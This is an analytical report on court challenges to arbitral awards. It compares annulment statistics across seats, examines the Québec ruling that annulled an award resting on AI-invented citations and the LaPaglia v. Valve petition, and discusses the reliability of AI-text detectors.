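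CMS found lower rates for some of the same places. For Hong Kong, it used figures from the city's main arbitration institution, which show eight annulled awards in four years and a success rate of 16%. In the Netherlands, it found four full or partial annulments between 2021 and 2025, or 11.8% of requests. In Chile, losing parties mostly use a complaint procedure (*recurso de queja*), and judges reject more than 95% of these complaints.

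CMS's *France* (2026) covers 87 decisions of the Paris Court of Appeal from 2022 to 2025. The court annulled 12 awards completely, which is the 14% in CMS's summary, and another four in part. Counting both, as Reed Smith does, gives 18%, the same as Reed Smith's rate for French appeal courts. France's supreme court upheld all 25 refusals to annul that came before it, but only six of eight annulments. In the other two cases, it held that the Paris judges had reviewed the merits by substituting their own view of what counted as an "investment" under a treaty.

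### Why England has rates of 38% and 4%

The lower English figure comes from CMS's *England* (2026), which used the annual reports of the Commercial Court, the London court that hears most challenges. Over the six court years from 2018–19 to 2023–24, parties filed 555 applications. Of these, 257 were appeals on a point of law under section 69, 184 alleged a serious irregularity under section 68, and 114 disputed the arbitrators' jurisdiction under section 67. Just under four applications a year succeeded, about 4% of those filed.

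CMS divided by every application, including settled, withdrawn and pending ones. Reed Smith divided by published decisions and left out section 69 appeals that a judge had refused to let proceed, which is where many appeals end. For example, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills's summary of the 2023–24 court report, on Conventus Law, lists 52 applications under section 69. Judges had refused permission in 21 and granted it in 10, and one appeal had succeeded. CMS counts that as 1 in 52. Reed Smith's method divides by a smaller number because it leaves out the 21 refusals and the undecided cases.

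The firms also disagree on the number of successes, so the denominators explain only part of the difference. Reed Smith found 68 in seven years, or almost ten a year, while CMS found four a year. Some of that gap exists because Reed Smith also included 14 decisions of the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. Timing probably matters more, because the Commercial Court counts outcomes soon after each court year ends, when many cases are still undecided.

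CMS records no successes among the 107 challenges filed in 2021–22, but 75 of them were still undecided in October 2023, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Commercial Court Report 2022–2023* (2024). CMS also writes that no party has won under section 68 since 2020–21. That can only be true if challenges are counted by the year they were filed, because the High Court upheld Nigeria's section 68 challenge in October 2023.

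*The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) gives a later count of the 2023–24 filings. Successes under section 67 had risen from one to three, out of 24 applications, and partial successes under section 68 from none to eight, out of 39. Including the one section 69 appeal that had already succeeded, at least 12 of 116 challenges, or 10%, had succeeded in full or in part. CMS's figure, based on the first count, was 2 of 113.

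The number of failed section 68 applications fell from 12 to 7 between the two reports, which is puzzling because a dismissal normally ends a case. Some applicants whose challenges were dismissed on paper may have revived them by asking for a hearing. The court's staff may also have sorted the outcomes differently. The eight partial successes deserve some caution until another year's report confirms them.

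The success rate for these filings depends on which ones are counted. Of the 63 applications under sections 67 and 68, 11 succeeded, or 17%. But judges had ruled on only 28 of them, and 39% of those succeeded. The first rate is more useful to a party estimating its chances before filing, and the second to one already preparing for a hearing.

Even specialists confuse getting permission to appeal with winning the appeal. Reed Smith states that only 19.5% of section 69 appeals succeeded in 2022–23 and 19.2% in 2023–24. Those percentages match the share of applications in which judges gave permission to appeal (9 of 46 and 10 of 52), not the share of appeals that succeeded.

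### Publication bias

Reed Smith's rates are probably also too high because courts and legal databases do not publish every decision, and they are more likely to publish an annulment than a routine refusal. Suppose parties challenge 100 awards and 10 challenges succeed. If a database includes all 10 successes but only 30 of the 90 failures, a researcher will find 10 successes in 40 decisions and report a rate of 25% instead of 10%.

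German courts tend to publish the decisions in which a challenge succeeded, so CMS concluded that its statistics could mislead and gave no German percentage in its overview. It has the same concern about France, which has no official register of all decisions. Reed Smith acknowledges this bias for every seat it studied. The gap between published and actual cases seems large in Hong Kong, where eight annulments at a success rate of 16% imply about 50 requests in four years, while Reed Smith found 27 published decisions in seven years.

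CMS's 4% figure for England is also biased, but downward, because it counts undecided cases as failures. The share of English applications that eventually succeed is probably between 4% and Reed Smith's 38%, and much closer to 4%.

### From challenges to corrected awards

A success rate covers only the awards that someone challenged. Calculating the share of all awards that courts correct also requires the total number of awards, which is hard to establish because of confidentiality. Reed Smith started with the 529 awards that London Maritime Arbitrators Association arbitrators issued in 2019. After adding other institutions, it estimated that arbitrators made 700 to 1,000 awards that year in arbitrations seated in England. It found published court decisions on challenges to 24 of them.

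On those figures, parties challenged between 2.4% and 3.4% of awards. If 38% of the 24 challenges succeeded, the courts corrected about nine awards, or 0.9% to 1.3% of the total.

CMS's 4% rate applies to all applications, of which there were 100 in the court year 2018–19 and 84 in 2019–20. On that basis, parties challenged roughly 8% to 14% of awards, a much higher rate than the 24 cases would give, and the courts corrected about four awards a year. Multiplying the 24 cases by 4% would give only one corrected award, or about 0.1%, because it would exclude most unsuccessful applications twice. Most of them never led to a published decision, so they are already missing from the 24.

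The next table compares the results of three counts with the same estimate of 700 to 1,000 awards. The last row is the roughest because it applies a 2019 estimate to later filings.

| Basis | Corrected awards a year | Share of all awards |
|---|---|---|
| All Commercial Court applications, at 4% | about 4 | 0.4% to 0.6% |
| Published decisions on 2019 awards, at 38% | about 9 | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Later count of 2023–24 filings | at least 12 | 1.2% to 1.7% |

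The challenge rate and the success rate are both very uncertain, but their errors partly cancel out when the two are multiplied to get the share of awards corrected. Missing unsuccessful challenges makes the challenge rate too low and the success rate too high. The share therefore stays within a fairly narrow range, and about 1% is a reasonable working figure for London.

This rate may not hold elsewhere. More than half of the estimated awards came from maritime arbitrators, and shipping disputes are a traditional source of section 69 appeals. A company that arbitrates in London under ICC rules has usually waived the right to that appeal, so it is less likely to get an award corrected. No comparable estimate of total awards exists for the other seats, and none of these figures covers American employment or consumer arbitration.

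### Which challenges succeed

Challengers do best where judges may decide the disputed question for themselves. In Reed Smith's English cases, half of the section 69 appeals succeeded once a judge had given permission, compared with 28% of jurisdiction challenges and 16% of complaints about serious irregularity. CMS puts the success rate of section 69 appeals after permission at 22%, but it again counted undecided appeals as failures. French judges also examine jurisdiction afresh, and that ground had the highest success rate in France, at 15%. The new limits on section 67 may lower the success rate of English jurisdiction challenges in arbitrations that began after July 2025.

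Public policy challenges rarely succeed. French parties argued this ground 137 times in Reed Smith's sample and won six times. English parties raised it in only five of 178 cases, perhaps because they have better options, and won once. In New York, "manifest disregard of the law", the ground closest to a complaint about legal error, succeeded in fewer than 3% of attempts.

Few corrections are for errors of law. CMS's figures imply about two successful section 69 appeals a year in the Commercial Court, and Reed Smith's imply about five across all English courts. That is between 0.2% and 0.7% of the 700 to 1,000 awards made each year. The number of corrections for wrong findings of fact is close to zero.

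Most other successful challenges concern how the arbitrators reached their decision. According to Reed Smith, the most common complaint under section 68 is that the arbitrators decided the case, or often the sum awarded, on a basis nobody had raised. *Statistics for Arbitration Act applications & two successful challenges under Section 68* (Hicks, 2026) describes two recent successes.

In one case, Chucks Farm supplied eggs to Stonegate, which held the farm's registration under a food-safety code and kept it after the contract ended. The arbitrator awarded the farm damages because he found that the contract contained an implied term requiring Stonegate to release the registration. Neither side had argued for such a term, and in February 2026 the judge held that the arbitrator should have raised the point with them first. Stonegate had to show that it had a reasonable argument against the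 term, but not that the argument would have changed the arbitrator's mind.

In the other case, arbitrators had awarded the manufacturer Echjay $4.4 million in lost profits because Indus Powertech had broken a promise not to compete. Indus had objected that Echjay might not have had the capacity to make the parts, or might not have got them approved in time. In April 2026 a judge found that the arbitrators had failed to deal with either objection.

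A careless AI draft might contain similar errors, such as a legal theory of the model's own or a missing defence. Both judges sent the awards back to the same arbitrators without deciding who should have won. The arbitrators may reach the same result with better reasons, so some of the "corrected" awards in the table above may leave the loser owing the same amount.

### Delay and cost

In England, an average of 419 days pass between the award and the court's judgment on a challenge, according to Reed Smith. For judgments from 2023 and 2024, the average was almost 540 days, partly because of a few extreme cases such as Nigeria's, which took 2,456 days. A party seeking to appeal on a point of law waits about four months to learn whether it has permission to appeal, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary.

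Other seats are no faster. New York's federal trial courts take an average of 442 days from the award to rule, and cases that go to appeal take 851. In France, a Court of Appeal decision takes almost three years on average and a supreme court decision almost five, although Reed Smith warns that repeated proceedings in some cases inflate both figures.

Long delays affect who challenges an award. A losing party may drop a good complaint if the sum is modest, or file a weak one over a large sum just to postpone payment. Reed Smith suspects that most English challenges fail partly because some parties file to delay payment. If so, a high failure rate partly reflects tactical litigation and is a weaker measure of the quality of the awards.

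Legal costs have a similar effect. A party that wins a challenge in the English High Court usually recovers 60% to 75% of its costs, so even a successful challenger bears some of the expense. In Hong Kong, a party that challenges an award and fails must normally pay nearly all of the other side's costs. Singapore had more than three times as many challenges as Hong Kong, although the main arbitration institutions in the two cities have comparable caseloads. In Dubai and Abu Dhabi, where losers of such cases pay the other side almost nothing, parties file often and rarely win. Costs don't explain everything, because each side also pays its own lawyers in New York, where challenges are few. Still, they are a reason not to treat a seat's challenge rate as a measure of its arbitrators' quality.

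### What a low rate can show

CMS presents the low success rates as good news, and for a party that wants to know whether its award will survive, they are.

The figures do not show that awards are usually right, because courts correct an award only if it contains an error, the error fits a legal ground, the loser decides to sue and the judge agrees. Suppose 50 of 1,000 awards are wrong, a fifth of the errors fit a ground, and half of the losers with such an error sue and win. The courts correct five awards. Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 are wrong, but most of the errors are misread contracts and mistaken facts, so only a twentieth fit a ground. If half of those losers sue and win, the courts again correct five. The court statistics would look the same in both cases, even though the second has four times as many wrong awards.

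Defenders of finality could fairly cite the low success rate of challenges as evidence that unfair hearings and ignored issues are uncommon. Courts examine those faults, and losers with millions at stake have a strong reason to look for them and good lawyers to help. The rate is much weaker evidence about misread contracts, because a lawyer who knows that no ground applies will advise the client to pay rather than challenge the award.

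Section 69 appeals come closest to a test, since judges do review the merits in them. In 2024–25 judges ruled on permission in 39 applications and granted it in 18. Of the appeals in Reed Smith's sample that went on to a published decision, half succeeded, meaning that the judges disagreed with the arbitrators on the law. That rate can't be applied to all awards, because these were awards that a losing party had chosen to appeal and another judge had found doubtful. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that challenges fail mainly because there is nothing to correct.

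These statistics are also poorly suited to detecting a rise in AI errors. Most of the awards they cover date from before arbitrators had usable drafting tools. Challenges in the Commercial Court rose from 116 in 2023–24 to 142 in 2024–25, and section 69 appeals rose most, from 53 to 73. The increase need not reflect careless AI drafting, because the number of challenges has varied widely before. It fell from 100 in 2018–19 to 71 in 2022–23, and CMS found that it roughly follows the number of awards. By October 2025, 83 of the 142 challenges were still undecided.

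## Why did a Québec court annul an award that cited invented cases?

On 22 April 2026 the Québec Superior Court annulled an award because the five legal sources behind the arbitrator's own analysis did not exist. This was the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. The judge, Martin Sheehan, accepted that he had no power to correct errors of law. He annulled the award on the ground that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI and failed to review the result.

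### A claim that came too late

Centre de Santé Osman provides residential care for adults under contract with a Montréal public health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. The two signed their contracts in August 2019, but the first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman sought about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars for the time in between. It first asked for back payment in August 2021. The authority refused and confirmed its refusal on 3 November 2021.

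The health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that represents care providers like Osman, had negotiated a national agreement that set the procedure for such disputes. The provider or ARIHQ had to give written notice of a disagreement within 90 days of the event or of learning about it, unless the authority and ARIHQ both agreed in writing to allow more time. Counted from the November refusal, the 90 days ended on 1 February 2022. ARIHQ gave notice on 1 August 2024, two and a half years later.

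The parties chose the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten names attached to the national agreement. The authority asked him to dismiss the claim for late notice, without considering whether it owed the money. He heard half a day of argument on 7 July 2025 and dismissed the claim on 8 August. ARIHQ and Osman applied for annulment on 5 and 6 November, just inside the three-month limit.

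### The public policy argument failed

ARIHQ and Osman first challenged the 90-day clause. Québec's Civil Code gives a party three years to sue for breach of contract, and article 2884, a rule of public policy ("public order" in Québec), forbids parties to agree on any other limitation period. If the clause was in effect a limitation period, Jeanniot had enforced something the law prohibits.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court said that an error of law is not a ground for annulment, even if the arbitrator has misread a rule of public policy. He relied on *Desputeaux v. Éditions Chouette* (2003), in which the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to look at what an award orders and not at the quality of its reasons. They may intervene only if the result cannot be reconciled with fundamental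 principles, so an award that is "surprising, or even legally tenuous" stands.

He added that the clause was not a limitation period anyway. A limitation period ends an existing right to sue, whereas a notice clause sets a condition the claimant must meet before that right arises. Québec's Court of Appeal drew this distinction in a 2012 construction case, *Infrabec*. It enforced a clause that gave a contractor 120 days to notify the owner of a claim and rejected the same argument about article 2884, so an award that enforces a similar clause can hardly offend Québec's public policy.

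So a real precedent from the province's highest court supported Jeanniot's result, but he had not cited it to support his own reasoning.

### The procedural argument succeeded

ARIHQ and Osman based their second argument on article 646 of Québec's Code of Civil Procedure, which allows annulment if the arbitrator did not follow the applicable arbitration procedure. They argued that Jeanniot had delegated part of his decision to a generative AI tool. Santé Québec replied that the article does not mention AI. The judge agreed, but pointed out that the article does not list any other specific procedural breach either. He had to work out what procedure the parties had agreed on.

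Justice Sheehan held that arbitrators must write their own decisions. He inferred this duty from the nature of arbitration, without pointing to any clause about AI or about who drafts the award. Parties who choose an arbitrator can expect that person to decide the case. Writing the reasons is part of deciding because, as the Court of Appeal had observed in 2008, people with judicial functions often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Québec law also obliges arbitrators to keep their deliberations secret, which the Court of Appeal had read as a ban on discussing the pending decision with outsiders. Justice Sheehan also relied on the need for public confidence.

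The duty allows arbitrators to use clerks, research assistants and translators, as long as they remain responsible for the text. The judge saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool.

Not every departure from the agreed procedure is enough for annulment. The judge took his test from earlier Court of Appeal decisions:

1. The breach must be significant. A formal irregularity that harmed nobody and could not have affected the outcome does not count.
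2. The court considers the nature of the breach in the particular arbitration, and whether it undermines the integrity of the process.
3. The court assesses how far the breach affected the award.

He found that the breach was significant and likely to shake the parties' confidence in this result and in arbitration generally. He reasoned that the invented decisions were central to the award, so a party could reasonably believe that a closer check would have made Jeanniot reconsider. He concluded that the breach probably had an important effect on the result.

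The judge ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. ARIHQ and Osman got this ruling 257 days after the award, less than the English average of 419, but they did not win the money. The new arbitrator has to deal with the same late notice and Court of Appeal precedent.

### How the judge inferred the use of AI

No expert had examined the award, and the judgment mentions no drafts, chat logs or testimony from the arbitrator. Santé Québec argued that without an expert the court should not find that Jeanniot had used AI, or even that the sources did not exist. The judge answered that facts in a civil case need only be more likely than not, and that anyone could look up the citations. Canadian courts give each judgment a unique number, called a neutral citation. 2005 QCCA 591 is the 591st judgment that the Québec Court of Appeal numbered in 2005, and it is not the judgment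 that the award described.

| Source cited in the award | Point of law | What a search found |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 article by Frédéric Bachand | Limitation periods and contractual forfeiture are different things | No trace of the article |
| *City of Montréal v. Syndicat des cols bleus*, 2005 QCCA 591 | Clear and reasonable forfeiture clauses are valid | An unrelated case |
| *Groleau v. Yellow Pages*, 2011 QCCS 5386 | Contractual forfeiture is lawful | An unrelated case |
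| *Tremblay v. Commission scolaire de la Jonquière*, 2002 CanLII 24357 | A forfeiture clause is not a limitation period | An unrelated case |
| *CHU Ste-Justine* arbitration, D.T.E. 2018-30 | A tribunal has accepted a 30-day contractual deadline | No such award, according to Québec's legal information service |

A real decision about a Concordia University employee has a number resembling the last one, 2018EXPT-30. The decision concerns a 30-day deadline in the Labour Code, not one in a contract, so it would not have supported the arbitrator's point either.

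These five were the only sources Jeanniot relied on for his own legal analysis. The other cases in the award appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments, so he is unlikely to have copied the fakes from a lawyer's brief.

Santé Québec also cited Federal Court rulings that had upheld immigration decisions made with Chinook, a government tool built on Excel. Justice Sheehan distinguished those rulings because the evidence in them showed that an officer made the decision and the software only displayed the file.

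The judge had good reason to infer that Jeanniot had used AI. People mistype case numbers and misremember names, but someone working by hand is unlikely to produce five plausible titles in a row that match no real source. Canadian judges have also seen many such citations. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Vernier, 2026) reports that 284 Canadian judgments had noted a faulty use of AI by November, 37 of them in Québec. Jeanniot has since confirmed that he used an AI tool, though not in the way the judge supposed.

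### Delegation, or only a failure to check?

Jeanniot told the trade publication *Global Arbitration Review* that he wrote the award himself, from his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He said he asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities only afterwards, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning", as Mayer Brown quotes him. He admitted he had not checked them and said he had trusted the service in good faith.

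If that is true, the tool only added fake support to a decision that a person had already made. No court has tested this account, and he has an obvious interest in it. The award gives some reason for doubt, because the invented cases appear in the main text as well as the footnotes, with whole sentences explaining what the Court of Appeal had supposedly held. Without those sentences, the award cites no law for its answer to the main legal question. Still, an arbitrator could have pasted them into a finished draft.

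The judge wrote both that Jeanniot's authority "was delegated" and that he had "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". The invented citations prove that he failed to review the outcome, since he would have discovered the problem by trying to open any one of the cases. They prove delegation only if one assumes that the tool that supplied the authorities also supplied the reasoning. That assumption is reasonable when every authority is fake, but the five citations are also consistent with Jeanniot's version.

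The court could have annulled the award on a narrower ground, without guessing how the arbitrator worked. The Court of Appeal had already upheld the annulment of an award that gave no reasons although the parties had agreed on a reasoned one. Reasons whose only legal support is fictitious are arguably not much better, and even the Spanish Constitutional Court, which forbids judges to assess the quality of reasons, allows annulment if they are a sham. Santé Québec could reasonably have replied that an arbitrator may state a legal conclusion without citing any case, so false citations should be no worse than none. The best answer is probably that false citations mislead the losing party, which may give up a good argument because it believes the Court of Appeal has settled the point, or waste money looking for a precedent that doesn't exist.

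ARIHQ and Osman originally also argued that Jeanniot had violated their right to be heard, but they withdrew this argument at the hearing. It might have been the simpler one, because no party can respond to a case that first appears in the award. The Singapore courts relied partly on this kind of unfairness when they annulled the copied award in the railway dispute.

### Did the fake cases change the result?

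The judge's finding that the breach probably affected the result is the weakest part of his reasoning. He moved from what a party could reasonably believe to what had probably happened, which is a different question, and his own discussion of public policy casts doubt on his answer to it. If Jeanniot had looked up the citations and found they were fake, he could have searched again, found *Infrabec* and still dismissed the claim. By Jeanniot's own account, he had decided the case before he asked for any citations.

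Two points support the judge. First, according to an argument noted in the judgment, another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion in a dispute that raised the same issue, so the outcome was not certain. Second, the fake authorities supported a mistake. The award treats the 90-day clause as a contractual forfeiture, meaning a deadline after which the right itself is lost. Justice Sheehan wrote that under Québec law a forfeiture must come from a statute, so the clause could not be one. Real research would probably have changed the reasoning, but it is much less clear that it would have changed the result. The invented citations are therefore hard to classify as an outcome-changing error.

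The award would almost certainly have survived if the tool had returned *Infrabec* and four other real cases and Jeanniot had pasted them in without reading them. He would have been just as careless, but every citation would have led to the right case and nobody would have had a reason to suspect AI. If one of the cases had been irrelevant, that would have been an ordinary error of law, which the court could not review.

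In practice, a party can use the ruling only if careless AI use has left visible traces. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (Simson, 2026), the lawyer Jeffrey Hamera calls the case "kind of an anomaly" because the arbitrator had not followed current practice in checking citations. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz also expects later cases to be harder, warning in *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co* that AI summaries of the facts or suggested wording on disputed points can steer an arbitrator without leaving any obvious hallucination. An arbitrator who uses a tool that retrieves real cases from a legal database is less likely to be caught than Jeanniot was, even if the award is just as wrong.

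### The limits the court set

Justice Sheehan wrote that his ruling does not mean every award must be annulled if it contains a wrong reference or if the arbitrator drafted it with AI. Under the same three-part test, a court could uphold an award if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. One invented case among ten real ones would probably not be enough to annul an award.

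The judge added that a court with wider powers of review might have upheld a decision like this one. Appeal judges may uphold a decision despite a procedural breach if they find no error in it. He left the point open because he did not need to decide it.

The ban on merits review normally protects the winner of an arbitration, but here it worked against Santé Québec, which could not save the award by showing that the arbitrator had decided correctly, even though it had a Court of Appeal precedent to support that argument. A judge who must assess the effect of a breach without reviewing the merits has to guess what a careful arbitrator would have done, and Justice Sheehan gave the benefit of the doubt to the side that had lost the arbitration.

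India's Supreme Court has been less forgiving, though not in arbitration cases. ANI's *SC Sets Aside NCLT Order Over AI-Generated Fake Citations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the court set aside the orders of a company law tribunal and its appeal tribunal in an insolvency dispute, because the first tribunal had relied on precedents invented by AI. The court called for zero tolerance from lawyers and judges. Judgments based on such precedents are void, according to Mittal's *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct* (2026). In September the court overturned a customs penalty of 4.25 billion rupees because the customs authority had used fake cases, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Penalty* (2026).

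A strict rule of this kind gives decision-makers a strong reason to check their citations. But if courts applied it to awards without asking how much the citation mattered, a losing party with no other complaint could escape a sound award because of one bad footnote. Québec's test avoids that, but it requires courts to guess how the citation affected the award.

### What commentators made of it

Most published comments approve of the result, but they disagree about what the arbitrator did wrong. Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, says the objection is to using language models to decide a case, in effect, and calls the invented authorities the "smoking gun". Ziegler and Cyr (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, fault the arbitrator for in effect delegating the drafting of his reasons. Hamera criticizes him simply for not being diligent.

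An arbitrator who lets a model write the reasons but then checks every line may still be in breach if the fault is delegated drafting, but has done nothing wrong if the fault is a lack of diligence. The judgment gives more support to the second reading, because the court allows AI as a drafting tool and compares it to a human assistant. But the court also says that the chosen arbitrator must draft the decision without delegating to third parties, and a later judge could quote that sentence against an arbitrator who checked every line.

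Blake (2026) takes a strict position in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*. Québec's courts have not gone that far. In September 2026 they issued joint guidelines that let judges use generative AI for some supporting tasks but not to replace their reasoning, assessment of evidence or deliberation, according to Saint-Arnaud (2026) in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*.

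Justice Sheehan listed as one risk of AI that computer programs follow a programmed logic to a predetermined result, which is a poor description of a language model. He also wrote that information entered into an AI tool becomes part of its database and may reach other users, but that depends on the tool and its settings. His conclusion about the invented authorities does not need either claim, but a party could use the second to argue that any arbitrator who uploads the case file to an AI model has broken the secrecy of deliberations.

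### How far the ruling carries

The judgment comes from a trial court in a domestic case, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. They may still find it useful, because Québec drew its ground for annulment from international texts. *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, notes that article 646 closely follows the matching grounds in the Model Law and the New York Convention.

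A foreign court would have to accept two steps. The first is Justice Sheehan's finding that parties who say nothing about AI have agreed that the arbitrator will personally write or at least verify the reasons. He relied partly on the secrecy of deliberations, which Québec's code requires but the Model Law does not mention. The Model Law does require reasons unless the parties agree otherwise, so a court could reach the same finding without the secrecy rule.

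The second step, the effect on the result, is likely to be harder to establish. The Model Law's drafting history suggests that a court may annul an award even if the defect did not matter, but Wolters Kluwer reports that courts generally look for some degree of seriousness. When a party opposes enforcement under the Convention, some courts ask it to show that the outcome would have been different without the irregularity. ARIHQ and Osman would have struggled to show that, given *Infrabec*. The blog post describes a direct causal link between the unverified authorities and the outcome, but it does not discuss that precedent.

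To annul an award, German law, which follows the Model Law, requires that the defect presumably affected the award. Gleiss Lutz expects the Québec ruling to send a strong signal in Germany and thinks German judges would ask whether the arbitrator had kept control of the final decision. Under that test, Jeanniot's account of how he worked could become the central issue.

Under section 68 of England's arbitration statute, a challenger would have to show substantial injustice. Mayer Brown explains that this means showing the arbitrators might well have reached a different conclusion. That is easier than proving the outcome would have been different, but a challenge could still fail if the result would have been the same without the fake citations. Under English law, a party may also lose the right to object to an invented case that the other side's lawyers cited during the arbitration if it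 could have discovered the fake with reasonable diligence. But if the fake case first appears in the award, as it did in Québec, nobody could have objected earlier.

French law offers a more direct argument, because only a natural person may act as an arbitrator. If a party showed that AI had in effect decided the case, it could claim that the arbitrators had not carried out their mandate. A party could also complain, without knowing who wrote the draft, that the arbitrators had relied on decisive material the parties never had a chance to debate.

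The Québec reasoning is much less useful to parties who have agreed to let AI decide. The judge protected an expectation that a particular person would make the decision, but parties who choose the AAA's AI Arbitrator have accepted a different procedure. Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a case comment from Canada, concludes that a party who has agreed to AI decision-making would have very little room to seek annulment. The agreed procedure requires a human reviewer, so such a party might still object if the reviewer signed the draft without reading it, but it would first have to find that out.

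## How does an arbitrator's or judge's use of AI come to light?

The Québec arbitrator's use of AI came to light because five citations could not be traced to any source. Without an invented case to point to, a party must show what the arbitrator did in private, and the law denies it access to most of the evidence.

### What the parties cannot see

Arbitrators deliberate in secret. On a panel of three, this lets each of them speak frankly, change their mind or lose a vote without the parties finding out. It also protects awards, because losing parties would otherwise search the arbitrators' emails for grounds to annul them. Secrecy normally covers drafts and notes as well, and it probably also covers an arbitrator's chatbot prompts and the replies.

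Parties usually cannot question the arbitrator either. In England, the House of Lords decided in *Duke of Buccleuch v Metropolitan Board of Works* (1872) that an arbitrator may give evidence about what happened in the proceedings, but not about how he reached his decision. Many US states have adopted the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act, a model statute from 2000 that gives arbitrators the same protection from testifying as judges. It makes an exception if a party first presents good evidence of corruption, fraud, partiality or misconduct. The exception does not cover claims that arbitrators exceeded their powers, which is how American lawyers have framed delegation to AI.

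Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that secrecy was one of the Québec court's reasons for condemning delegated drafting. But secrecy also makes such delegation hard for a suspicious party to discover. Some guidelines now ask arbitrators to disclose their use of AI, but parties must still rely on the arbitrator to do so.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia, an American consumer, tried to prove that his arbitrator had used AI, without any invented cases to point to. He bought computer games on Steam, an online store run by Valve, and claimed that Valve's monopoly had made him overpay by about $3,267. Steam's user agreement required arbitration, which the AAA administered. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard the case together with those of 22 other users over ten days in December 2024, and rejected all of LaPaglia's claims on 7 January 2025.

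In April LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to vacate the award. His lawyer, Morrow (2025), argued in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* that Saydah had combined the cases without consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and handed his role as decision-maker to AI.

Part of the evidence for AI use was timing. The parties filed their last brief on 23 December, and the 29-page award followed 15 days later, although the hearing had produced a 2,000-page transcript. According to a sworn statement, Saydah said during breaks in the hearing that he wanted to decide quickly because of a trip to the Galápagos Islands. He issued the award on the day he was due to leave. This shows a motive for haste, but 29 pages in 15 days is only about two pages a day, and an arbitrator can start writing during the hearing.

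Saydah had also mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. That shows he knew the tool and liked saving time with it, but it is weak evidence that he used it for an award.

The best evidence was a set of statements about the games industry that, according to Morrow, appeared nowhere in the record and had no source. In one, Saydah wrote that Roblox innovates with "more mature content like horror elements". Morrow called this false, saying Roblox is a children's game. The statement may well be true, because Roblox hosts games made by its users and horror games are among the popular ones.

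Another statement is more suspicious than Morrow noticed. Saydah wrote that Sony and Microsoft had partnered "just last year" to explore cloud gaming. The companies announced that partnership in May 2019, more than five years before the award. A language model echoing an old news article could easily make this mistake, but so could a person copying the same article. Either way, LaPaglia had a possible complaint, because he never had a chance to respond to the statement.

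According to Morrow, the award also did not rule on LaPaglia's separate claim over a defective game, although LaPaglia had testified about it and Valve had cross-examined him. An AI summary of 23 similar cases might well omit the one claim that was different. Morrow blamed the combined hearing, which is just as plausible.

Valve answered that the only evidence was a test in which a law clerk had asked ChatGPT about one paragraph. That answer was unfair to the rest of the petition. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* recounts that Valve also accused LaPaglia's arbitration counsel of having recently been sanctioned by an arbitrator for citing cases fabricated by AI, and said that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia judgment that does not contain it.

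The blog traced the quotation to an editor's note printed with the judgment in an old volume, which a legal AI company has reproduced online. An outsider can't tell whether a careless lawyer copied the note by hand or an AI tool supplied it, and LaPaglia had the same difficulty with the award.

Reynolds reports in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that Valve also argued that people, too, write awkwardly and get facts wrong. Pashaeva (2025) likewise concludes in *AI and Exceeding Power* that timing and style are not enough without further evidence that the arbitrator relied on AI.

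### Why the court never reached the question

Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) on 9 December 2025. She did not consider the AI allegation because the court had no jurisdiction.

The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts the power to hear a petition to vacate. A party must show that its petition raises a question of federal law, or that the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. LaPaglia had made a federal antitrust claim in the arbitration. But in *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), the Supreme Court told judges to look only at the petition to vacate, and the judge found that LaPaglia's petition raised no issue of federal law.

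The sum at stake was also too small. Saydah had awarded nothing, and LaPaglia's damages would have come to $9,800.16 even if tripled, as antitrust law allows. He would have needed about $65,200 in legal fees to pass the threshold. The judge held that he had not substantiated that amount and that she could not count the fees anyway.

State courts can hear such petitions, but Valve told the judge that a Washington State court had already confirmed the award in June 2025. Most consumer disputes involve far less than $75,000, so consumers who suspect an arbitrator used AI will usually have to go to state court.

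### Can software recognise AI writing?

Asking ChatGPT whether AI wrote a text is a poor test. ChatGPT has no general record of the text it has produced for other people, and a suspicious question can prompt it to agree. The reasons it gave the clerk, including awkward phrasing, redundancy and overgeneralisation, fit a tired human writer at least as well. The clerk also tested only one paragraph, which he took from an identical award that Valve had made public in another case, because the award itself was confidential and ChatGPT was not a secure place for it.

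Specialised detectors compare a text with patterns in known human and AI writing. The early ones were unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 after reporting that it recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. That year, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the essays. This is a serious problem in international arbitration, where many people write awards in their second or third language.

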